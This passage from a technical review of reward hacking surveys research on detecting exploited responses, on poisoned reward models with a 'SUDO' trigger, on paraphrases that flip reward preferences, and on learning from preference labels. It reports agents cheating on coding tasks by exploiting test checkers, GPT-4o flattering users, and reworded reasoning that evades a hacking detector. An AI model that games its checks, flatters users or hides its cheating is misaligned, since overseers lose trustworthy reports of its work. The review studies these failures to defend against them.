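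They had no true reward to compare with the learned one, so they asked GPT-4 to identify exploited responses. It marked a response as exploited if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

In InfoRM's space, the marked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others and formed a separate group. This held for all four models on prompts from all fifteen datasets. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In a 2024 run on the helpfulness prompts, the cluster index jumped between training steps 600 and 700.

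The unmarked responses came from the same trained policies but still overlapped with the reference responses, so training alone didn't make a response an outlier. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that exploited responses cluster away from ordinary ones.

But GPT-4's three criteria describe exploits that almost any reader would notice. In the earlier refund example, a clear and polite reply with the wrong deadline isn't repetitive, overcautious or off topic, so GPT-4 would probably have treated it as normal even if training had made it common. The experiments therefore don't show whether subtle exploits are outliers too. Miao and colleagues present the separation in plots and don't report how many marked responses the outlier test misses or how many good ones it wrongly flags.

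### Where the outlier test failed

Miao and colleagues did not find this pattern for the same kind of responses in a standard reward model's space. The responses were more scattered there, and an outlier was not reliably an exploited response. The 2024 paper had found the same thing. Standard reward models are also trained on preference labels, so that training alone isn't enough to make exploited responses stand out.

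Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the bottleneck. A standard reward model's internal state retains a lot of information unrelated to preference, so a response can be unusual because of its topic or format. An off-the-shelf text embedding should have this problem too, because it isn't trained to discard such information, but Miao and colleagues didn't test one.

Even in InfoRM's space, whether exploited responses stood out depended on the distance measure. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, exploited and normal responses overlapped heavily. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, was close to zero for almost all responses. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the groups. This can happen when the change that marks exploited responses is very unusual but small compared with ordinary variation.

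This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because it used only Llama2-7B and prompts from one dataset, AlpacaFarm. Euclidean distance can still be useful, since the 2024 index relied on it and rose sharply when outliers appeared, perhaps because the index measured the positions of whole clusters rather than single responses.

Both failures weaken the case for diverse labeling as commonly practiced. A team that runs k-center on a frozen embedding usually measures straight-line distance, in a space that was not trained to discard irrelevant information. The closest equivalents that Miao and colleagues tested did not reliably identify exploited responses.

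### Penalizing distance during training

The 2025 extension also uses the distance to keep the policy from producing outliers. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximizes

$$\hat r(x,y)-\gamma\,D(s)$$

where $s$ is the vector of the response and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma=0.1$, the best setting in the experiments, a typical response at a distance of 11.3 loses 1.13 points and an outlier at 30 loses 3. The outlier therefore needs a learned reward almost 1.9 points higher to be equally attractive.

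A KL penalty applies whenever the policy's word probabilities change, even if the policy is only rephrasing the same answer. The distance penalty lets the policy rephrase as long as the response's vector stays in the usual range. GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against policies trained with InfoRM alone or with InfoRM and a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the distance-penalized policy won and lost, in that order, and the rest were ties.

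| Model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

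The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some exploitation. On those prompts, the Qwen policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. The distance penalty had a large advantage over a KL penalty on the helpfulness prompts but only a small one on the harmlessness prompts.

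These win rates are better evidence than the low MOP of the penalized policies. The penalty acts directly on the distance that determines MOP, so a low value mainly confirms that the penalty worked. MOP would also be low if the policy had found exploits close to the mean.

### Reference responses and labeled responses

A response's distance from the reference policy's responses can differ greatly from its distance to the labeled ones. Suppose the reference policy answers 10% of refund questions with a story, but the labeling team compared only plain replies. The outlier test would not flag a new story, although no label constrains its reward. If the team had instead asked people to write strange refusals and labeled hundreds of them, a similar refusal from the trained policy might be an extreme outlier even though the labels would cover it well.

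Miao and colleagues prove that the two kinds of distance agree if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the linear theory described earlier, and the labeled responses are independent draws from the reference policy with an average vector of zero. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw, so the matrix built from labeled pairs is about twice the matrix built from reference responses. The distance penalty then lowers the reward in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after labeling, much like the uncertainty penalty that Zhu and colleagues analyzed.

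Diverse selection violates the assumption of independent draws because it deliberately changes which responses get labels. If a team chooses to label rare stories, the uncertainty about stories falls, but the distance penalty stays the same. The assumption also fails in the experiments because the labels came from Anthropic's existing datasets, not from the four reference policies. The proof is therefore a reason to expect the penalty to work in a simplified setting. It doesn't show that exploited responses were far from the labeled responses, and Miao and colleagues did not measure that distance.

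### Distance and failure in robots

The best evidence for a frozen embedding comes from robotics. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, studied a robot policy called π0.5, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They asked whether the policy fails more often when the images look unlike those in its training data. For each new image $o$, they computed

$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert f(o)-z_j\rVert$$

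where $f(o)$ is the image's embedding and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are its $k=10$ nearest neighbors among the embeddings of the training images. This is close to the quantity that k-center tries to keep small, except that it averages over ten neighbors instead of using only the nearest.

The robot attempted tasks in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and LIBERO-plus, which adds changes such as new camera angles and lighting. A real two-armed robot also removed a pen lid and unplugged an ethernet cable. O'Mahoney and Havoutis compared the nearest-neighbor score with four alternatives, measuring each by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

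| Detector | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Pen lid | Ethernet | Mean, whole attempt | Mean, single moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, image features | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbors, after the language model | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis, image features | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Learned probability of the image features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
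| Disagreement among sampled movements | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Straight-line distance to the nearest neighbors beat Mahalanobis distance here, the reverse of the ranking in InfoRM's space. One likely reason is that InfoRM's training pushes all vectors toward a single normal distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe well. Images from many robot tasks probably form many irregular clusters, where distance to the nearest neighbors is more meaningful. The best distance measure therefore depends on the shape of the data, so a team can't just copy it from another application.

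The choice of features mattered even more. With the same nearest-neighbor formula, features taken after the policy's language model lowered the mean AUROC from 0.82 to 0.57. On LIBERO, the AUROC was 0.31, so failures usually looked more familiar than successes. The features that scored 0.82 came from SigLIP, a pretrained vision model, but the developers had already fine-tuned it as part of the robot policy. O'Mahoney and Havoutis then kept it frozen.

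In the two real tasks, distance was informative when the camera could clearly show the failure. A cable that is still plugged in is easy to see, and the AUROC for that task was 0.94. Pen-lid failures often began with a correct grasp that slipped, which the camera could hardly show, and the AUROC for single moments in that task was only 0.56. The image features lacked the information that determined success, like a text embedding that doesn't capture the refund deadline.

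These results are hard to apply to preference labels for two reasons. First, the robot's training data consisted of demonstrations, so similarity to them suggests that the robot is doing well. Preference data also include responses that people rejected, so a new response close to a labeled one may resemble a bad response. Second, the robot's failures were accidents by a policy that had learned mainly from demonstrations, not exploits of a flawed learned reward.

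O'Mahoney and Havoutis then used the distance as a reward, giving the policy less reward the farther an image was from the training data. They warn that a policy could exploit this by staying in familiar positions and never finishing the task, so they kept a large penalty for failed attempts. Success at unplugging the cable rose from 46% before this training to 87% with the new reward, compared with 72% with a simpler reward based on success or failure. On the pen lid, where the distance was a poor guide to failure, success rose from 42% to 52% with the new reward and 48% with the simpler one, and the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant.

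### An embedding trained to recognize hacking

Another approach is to train the embedding on known examples of exploitation. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used 7,114 records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. Each record had yes-or-no labels for whether the agent received the reward, whether it cheated to get it, and whether its instructions told it to cheat. The agents cheated because a prompt asked them to, not because of reinforcement learning.

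Belenky and colleagues trained a small network, with about 14 million parameters, to place records on a sphere. The more answers two records differed on, the farther apart they were meant to be, with a target distance of 2/3 per differing answer. For example, an honest success and a successful hack by an agent told to cheat differ in two answers, so their target distance is 4/3. A simple classifier then learned to recognize hacks from the embeddings.

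On 690 records from tasks absent from its training data, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947, and it caught 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a subset of 442 records, it caught 91%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, a large language model used as a judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that their classifier costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record.

Belenky and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to discover types of hacking without predefined categories. They clustered the embeddings, asked a language model to name the clusters, added the names to the training data and repeated the process. The clusters were almost unrelated to whether an agent had cheated. Their adjusted mutual information with the hack label was 0.054, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Belenky and colleagues concluded that the cluster names reflected the naming prompt more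 than the data. The classifier used a later version of the embedding, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the failure suggests that labeling examples from every cluster may not cover every exploit.

Most of the successful detector's signal came from the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed this text, the AUROC fell to 0.621. A new network trained without the reasoning reached 0.763 but caught only 23% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Rewording the reasoning while keeping every command the same let 7 of 30 hacks escape detection. In an artificial sequence built to look honest, changing one token raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 87.7%. A policy trained against such a detector might learn to change its wording instead of its behavior.

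### Detecting an exploit and predicting it

All of these methods score behavior that has already occurred. InfoRM's outlier test needs responses from the changed policy, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 index reacts with some delay. Late detection can still be useful. In the 2025 experiments, stopping training when MOP rose improved the policy trained on a standard reward model enough that it beat one trained with a KL penalty. But a team choosing labels before training would need to know which responses will become outliers, and the test doesn't predict that.

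Researchers can, however, build a detector before the policy changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that almost never cheated on their programming tasks at first. The program that checked its answers had known flaws, such as letting a solution end the tests early and report success. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model frequently exploited these flaws.

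Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the detector, a small network, to recognize cheating from the hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally) of only the original model as it processed examples written by a different language model. The examples showed cheating, considering cheating but solving the task honestly, and solving it without considering cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then applied the detector, unchanged, to 553 responses from the later model. Its AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995. It caught every response that fixed rules had identified as cheating and flagged 14 others, ten of which contained exploit-related reasoning according to a language model judge.

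This is good evidence that a representation fixed before reinforcement learning can still be informative afterward. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a version without labels for cheating and clustered its outputs. On average, responses that later cheated moved toward clusters associated with cheating before the first token the judge marked. Unlabeled structure was therefore more useful here than in the clustering attempt by Belenky and colleagues, although the training texts deliberately included cheating.

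The detector used hidden states from the policy's own model and examples of a known exploit. Neither the experiments in this section nor the *DRIFT* maps described earlier tested whether such exploits are far from preference labels in a general text embedding.

A direct test would check how well distance to the nearest labeled response separates exploited responses from good ones that score equally high. This comparison is important because a distance measure that only detects change would also flag improvements.

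Knowing an exploit in advance also helps with labeling, because a team can write examples of it and ask annotators to compare them with honest solutions. An exploit that nobody has imagined is harder to handle, because the team has no examples to label or to train a detector on.

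## Reward model errors that embedding distance misses

An embedding can help a team find an exploit only if it captures what the exploit changes. InfoRM's space captured gross failures because preference labels had shaped it. But developers train general text embeddings to place texts with the same meaning close together, and so to play down differences in wording, length, formatting and tone. Reward models often overvalue those features, so an exploited response may lie very close to a good one.

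### Differences that text embeddings play down

Developers usually train a text embedding on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors in each pair closer and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. A curt answer and a gushing one can both match the same question, so training gives little weight to the difference between them. This suits a search engine, whose users want the right document whatever its tone, but it is a drawback when choosing which responses to label for preference, because annotators and reward models react to tone. BAL-PM instead uses the raw internal states of a language model, which probably keep more information about style because the next word of a text depends on it.

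Suppose a pool contains a plain reply and a flattering reply to each of 1,000 questions. The two replies to a question are 0.1 apart, and replies to different questions are at least 1 apart. Greedy k-center then picks one reply to every question before it picks a second reply to any. After 1,000 picks, every candidate is within 0.1 of a labeled reply, but the labels may not include any comparison between the plain and flattering replies to the same question. If the reward model overrates flattery by 2 points, the policy can gain those points on every question by moving 0.1. The prediction of where the policy goes would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone find the exploit. Unlike the omitted refund deadline, flattery appears in these vectors, but the difference is too small to affect the selection.

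Faults of manner like this can appear in answers on any topic. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believed this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

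ChatGPT's users ask about almost everything, so those ratings presumably covered a huge range of topics. More ratings of the same kind would probably have made the problem worse. It would have been more useful to have annotators who were told to watch for flattery compare a flattering and a candid answer to the same question. The episode illustrates the problem but doesn't test it, because OpenAI published no embeddings of the responses.

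### Rewording that reverses a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a precise definition of one error that distance in meaning should miss. Take a prompt $x$, a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$. Change them in a way that preserves their content, so that people would still prefer the same response. The reward model shows preference instability on this pair if some such change gives

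$$\hat r(x,y_c)>\hat r(x,y_r)\qquad\text{but}\qquad \hat r(\tilde x,\tilde y_c)<\hat r(\tilde x,\tilde y_r)$$

where the tildes mark the changed versions.

The researchers, at ETH Zürich, searched for paraphrases that have this effect. They calculated which words in each response most affected its score, asked GPT-4o to make small edits at those positions, and repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. In a separate test, they left the original text unchanged and added a stock warning to the better response that it might be harmful or misleading, and a stock assurance to the worse one that it was helpful and safe. They tried up to five such pairs of phrases.

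They tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a safety-trained model called Beaver, and a model that other researchers had poisoned with bad training data. The comparisons came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The flip rates below count only pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Data | Correct before changes | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by appended phrases |
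|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, 4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork, 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver, 7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Beaver, 7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned, 7B | Harmlessness | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
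| Poisoned, 7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

Adding "SUDO", the trigger word planted in the poisoned model, to the prompt flipped more than 92% of the model's correct preferences on both datasets.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary rewording flips a preference, because the researchers kept searching until they found a change that worked. But reinforcement learning also searches for wording that scores well, so the rates are a reasonable warning about what a policy could find. The low accuracy before any changes suggests that the models ranked many of these pairs correctly by a narrow margin, which would make them easy to flip. The paraphrases are better evidence than the appended phrases, because a reader could reasonably think less of an answer that ends by warning that it may be misleading, so adding that warning may not preserve the content.

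The paper doesn't measure how far the edits move a response in a general text embedding, but swapping a few words for synonyms should move it very little. If so, the learned reward changes steeply over short distances, and the smoothness bound behind k-center allows a large error even close to a labeled response.

### Unseen prompts and unseen responses

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well reward models handle unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained smaller reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses by 17 language models. They then tested the smaller models on familiar or new prompts, with responses by the same 17 language models or by four others.

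For familiar prompts and familiar response models, Hong and colleagues report the percentage of pairs in the right order. In the other three cases they ranked four responses per prompt and report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.705 means that 85.3% of pairs are in the right order. On that common scale, the reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss did as follows:

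| Base of the reward model | Both familiar | New prompts only | New response models only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts lowered reward model performance by less than one percentage point, while responses from new models lowered it by about four to six. Combining the two was hardly worse than using responses from new models alone. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference data should include responses from many different language models. This is a problem for methods like BAL-PM, whose entropy term spreads labels over prompts only.

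The comparison has two weaknesses. The new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones, so they probably covered similar topics, and a reward model trained only on recipes might still misjudge responses to a legal question. The four new models may also have written responses of more similar quality than the original 17, which ranged from the weak Pythia-12B to GPT-4. That would make their responses harder to rank even if their style was familiar.

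Hong and colleagues trace much of the problem to the size of the hidden state, the vector $h$ that the reward model computes just before its final layer. The reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\,\cos\psi$$

where $w$ contains the final layer's weights and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments, the length of $w$ stayed near 1. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, even after the model ranks a pair correctly, so training kept pushing the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses further apart. Their lengths became much more varied, and on unseen data they fell in a different range.

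Suppose two hidden states point in the same direction, with $\cos\psi=0.1$, but have lengths of 20 and 50. With $\lVert w\rVert=1$, their rewards are 2 and 5. The cosine distance between the states is zero, so a coverage measure based on it would treat the two responses as identical.

To limit this growth, Hong and colleagues added a penalty on the squared average reward in each training batch. On new prompts with responses from new models, the penalty raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.5%. It had a more noticeable effect on reinforcement learning, where the policy's true reward stopped improving halfway through training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalized one.

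Results from other losses partly support this account. A loss that pushes the rewards further apart did worse than the standard loss in every case. But a loss that removes the effect of reward size also did worse, so the length of the hidden state must contain useful information too.

On RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

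### Why close pairs teach the reward model less

Even if a team does label two nearly identical responses, the reward model may learn little from the label. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a training update depends on how far apart the two responses are inside the reward model. For the weights of the final layer, the length of the gradient on one comparison is exactly

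$$\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)\big)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$$

The left factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the right factor is the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. If the reward model gives both responses in a pair the same score, the left factor is 0.5. A pair 10 units apart then produces an update of length 5, and a pair 0.2 units apart produces one of length 0.1, although the model is equally wrong about both pairs.

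Xie and colleagues prove a similar upper limit for the rest of the network under a smoothness assumption. They also grouped real comparisons by prediction error and found that, within each group, the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and had the weakest gradients. Many of these pairs match a correct solution with a copy that has one decisive mistake, like two refund replies that differ only in the deadline.

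Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a running average of the distance between responses and divides it by the pair's own distance. Across all four combinations of two base models and two datasets, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy over all categories rose by 1.2 to 1.7. The largest gains came from the closest pairs. In a best-of-$n$ test with one of the base models, NormBT also selected responses with a higher true reward, as judged by a larger reward model, for up to about 400 responses per prompt. The method is risky with human labels because it also gives more weight to close pairs that annotators got wrong.

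This distance is measured in the reward model's own final layer, which changes during training, so it differs from the distance in a general text embedding. If the reward model is a weighted sum of frozen embeddings, the two distances are the same, and the formula gives the whole gradient. For a team using such a model, covariance selection tends to pass over close pairs because it favors long difference vectors, and ordinary training learns slowly from the few close pairs that are selected. ActiveDPO reduces the selection bias because it scales every pair's gradient to length one.

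### Diversity that embedding measures don't capture

Embedding distance can also mislead developers about how varied a policy's responses are. Those trying to prevent the kind of collapse described earlier for image models usually check their results by counting different words or measuring how spread out the outputs are in an embedding.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper on creative writing, measures two other features of stories, their emotional arc and type of opening. Both became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to implicit signals in the preference data that favor certain patterns, and to training that exploits and amplifies those signals.

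Suppose a model writes one story about a lighthouse and another about a divorce, and both begin with a character waking up and end with a reconciliation. A text embedding would probably place them far apart because their subjects differ. If every candidate in a labeling pool shares that structure, k-center can select a diverse set that never gives annotators a different ending to prefer. Every candidate would then be close to a labeled one in the embedding, but the reward model's preference for reconciliations would remain untested.

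### Representations that register style

Someone who favors labeling coverage could reply that this argument applies only to embeddings that miss style, and that a team could choose or train one that captures it. Some evidence, part of it from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, suggests that this is possible.

The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to each reward model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a classifier to distinguish original pairs from altered pairs that had reversed the reward model's preference, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. For paraphrases of the harmlessness data, with the larger Skywork model, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time using the raw hidden states and 94.6% using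 the sparse features.

The autoencoder computes its features from the hidden states, so those states must already contain the information. But the classifier used averages over all the words in a response, and averaging raw states can hide a pattern that appears in only a few words. Extracting features from each word before averaging preserves more of it. A team that averages a language model's hidden states to get one vector per response may therefore lose evidence of style that was present in those states.

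The classifier's success depended partly on GPT-4o's paraphrasing style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%, still well above the 53.5% for raw states.

The researchers also used the sparse features to correct the reward model's scores. They learned a weight for each feature and added the weighted sum to the reward, leaving the reward model unchanged. The correction restored 81 to 100% of the preferences that appended phrases had reversed. For paraphrases, it restored 21 to 65% on the harmlessness data and 52 to 82% on TruthfulQA. It kept at least 85% of the originally correct preferences throughout.

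A simpler repair suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most. On paraphrases with the poisoned model, this restored 35.4% of preferences, but suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%. Paraphrasing seems to affect too many features for this repair to isolate. The researchers suggest monitoring these features during reinforcement learning, but they haven't tried it yet.

In a much larger experiment, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called POLAR to recognize differences between policies. For each prompt or opening passage, one language model writes two continuations and another writes one. POLAR learns to score two continuations by the same model higher than two by different models. All three start from the same text, so their topic helps little in telling the models apart, and POLAR has to learn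 from differences in style, habits and ability. The training data came from 184 models and model checkpoints and contained 3.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 human rankings of three responses each.

During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 model this way, using the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR, and its average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. When they left out the stage in which POLAR learns to tell policies apart, the average was 60.8. Learning to recognize differences between policies therefore helped POLAR judge quality. But POLAR returns a score for two texts rather than a position in a space, so a team would have to adapt it before using it to measure coverage.

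A cheaper alternative would be to embed the response and the reference answer with an off-the-shelf model and use their similarity as the reward. However, a copy of the reference with the wrong refund deadline could outscore a correct answer that is worded differently.

An embedding that gives poor results as a similarity reward may still work for coverage. Similarity works as a reward only if better responses lie closer to the reference. Coverage needs nearby responses to have similar reward errors, so that a label on one helps correct the others, and this can hold even if good responses are scattered across the space. The wrong deadline is a problem for both uses.

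A team can make the reward model less sensitive to style instead of making the embedding more sensitive to it. *reWordBench* (2025), which benchmarks reward models on transformed inputs, also trained a reward model with a penalty that pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase closer together. This model lost less accuracy than a standard one when the inputs changed, even under a transformation very unlike paraphrasing. When used for alignment, it also led to better outputs than the standard model, according to a language model judge.

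If rewording no longer changes the score much, distance in meaning becomes a better guide to where the reward model is wrong. However, the improvement did not extend to safety comparisons, presumably because the training data contained no explicit examples of them. Making the reward model less sensitive to wording still required training data that covered the right topics.

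## Experiments comparing diverse, uncertain, random and on-policy labeling

A labeling rule can make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy, because the extra accuracy may be about behavior that the policy never produces. The most direct way to compare rules is to train a policy with each one and measure that policy's true reward. Most researchers who do this use simulated robots, because a formula can supply both the labels and the true reward.

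### Greedy k-center selection on a walking robot

*B-Pref* tested greedy k-center selection on Quadruped, a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The robot learned with PEBBLE, an algorithm that repeatedly collects labels, updates the reward model and improves the policy. Simulated teachers compared 50-step segments of the robot's behavior. The benchmark's most reliable teacher always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Others get 10% of pairs wrong, give more weight to the end of a segment, or label near-ties as equal.

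Over ten runs, choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about led to better policies than choosing pairs at random. K-center selection did no better than random selection and took longer to run. Running k-center on a shortlist of uncertain pairs did worse than using uncertainty alone. With the teacher that labels near-ties as equal, the uncertainty rules received more "equal" labels than the other rules but still produced better policies.

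The researchers joined all the raw states from both segments of a pair into one long list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between these lists, without using a pretrained embedding. Two pairs could therefore be far apart just because the robot's legs were at different points in the same stride. This is a fair test of k-center in a crude space, but the result may not carry over to an embedding that places similar gaits close together.

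Random choice also had an advantage here. Before any labeling, PEBBLE rewards the robot for exploring states unlike those it has already visited. The pool was therefore varied from the start, and a random sample of a varied pool covers much of it.

### Labels on behavior the policy no longer produces

Elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because the rules try to improve the reward model everywhere, although the policy only needs it to be accurate for the behavior it is currently producing.

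Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which segments to label, using an agent that has to travel from (1, 1) to (10, 10) and can move at most one unit in each direction per step. The agent gets only eight labels, each comparing two five-step segments. They ran PEBBLE with random selection and with selection by disagreement among several reward models. Both rules usually picked segments from places where the current policy rarely went. The agent learned much faster when the labels compared segments it had just produced.

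A simple bound shows why recent behavior matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average error in estimating long-term value from the learned reward. The average error in the policy's estimated long-term value is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.02 can add up to 2 points. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't enter the bound at all. But the bound only concerns how well the agent evaluates its current behavior, and to improve, it also has to try something else. The underlying learning algorithm encourages varied actions, and Hu and colleagues found that this encouragement was important for performance.

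To fix this, they choose pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. They list a selection buffer of 100 for PEBBLE, so random selection from a full buffer would take only about one segment in ten from the last ten trajectories.

Hu and colleagues' full method, QPA, also takes half of the experience used to update the policy from recent trajectories and trains the reward model on many shorter clips cut from each labeled pair. They tested it on six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks, with five runs each. The table gives average returns for the movement tasks and success rates for the manipulation tasks, with standard deviations. PEBBLE selected its pairs by disagreement.

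| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
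| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA had the higher average on every task. The gains on the two Walker tasks were large, but those on the manipulation tasks were small compared with the variation between runs.

To isolate the effect of query selection, Hu and colleagues added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE on the Walker and Cheetah tasks, and returns rose considerably. They also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the segments chosen for labeling. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual choices and much higher for recent segments. It directly measures how well the labels match the policy's location, although it uses probability instead of distance.

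They then tested whether spreading some of the labels more widely would help. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from all past experience, the policies did worse than when every query came from recent behavior. This is evidence against labeling a random sample of the past, but it isn't quite a test of diverse labeling, because no rule chose the extra pairs to fill gaps. A robot's past also consists largely of clumsy movements it has learned to avoid. A team that labels a language model's responses before training has a different problem, since the policy may start producing responses that aren't in the pool yet.

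Some variety among recent segments was still useful. Shrinking the buffer to five trajectories did not always help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that pairs from a very small buffer are often too similar to be informative.

Recent labels also can't make up for a teacher that uses the wrong criterion. The simulated teacher for Cheetah scored behavior only by forward speed, so it preferred a robot sliding forward while lying down to one standing still. Policies trained on its labels moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over. With 100 labels from people, the robot moved more naturally. Choosing different pairs would probably not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the teacher's judgments.

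### Labels from a fixed pool of exploration

Labels on recent behavior aren't always necessary. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained robots for several teachers with conflicting goals. In their version of Cheetah, one teacher wanted fast movement and the other slow, energy-efficient movement. The method learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies that balance the teachers' goals differently.

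The teachers compared only pairs from 100,000 steps of exploration before policy training. During that exploration, the robot earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, as in PEBBLE. The teachers added labels throughout training, but the pool never changed. The method is therefore close to labeling a varied pool in advance, except that the variety comes from how the robot explored rather than how pairs were selected.

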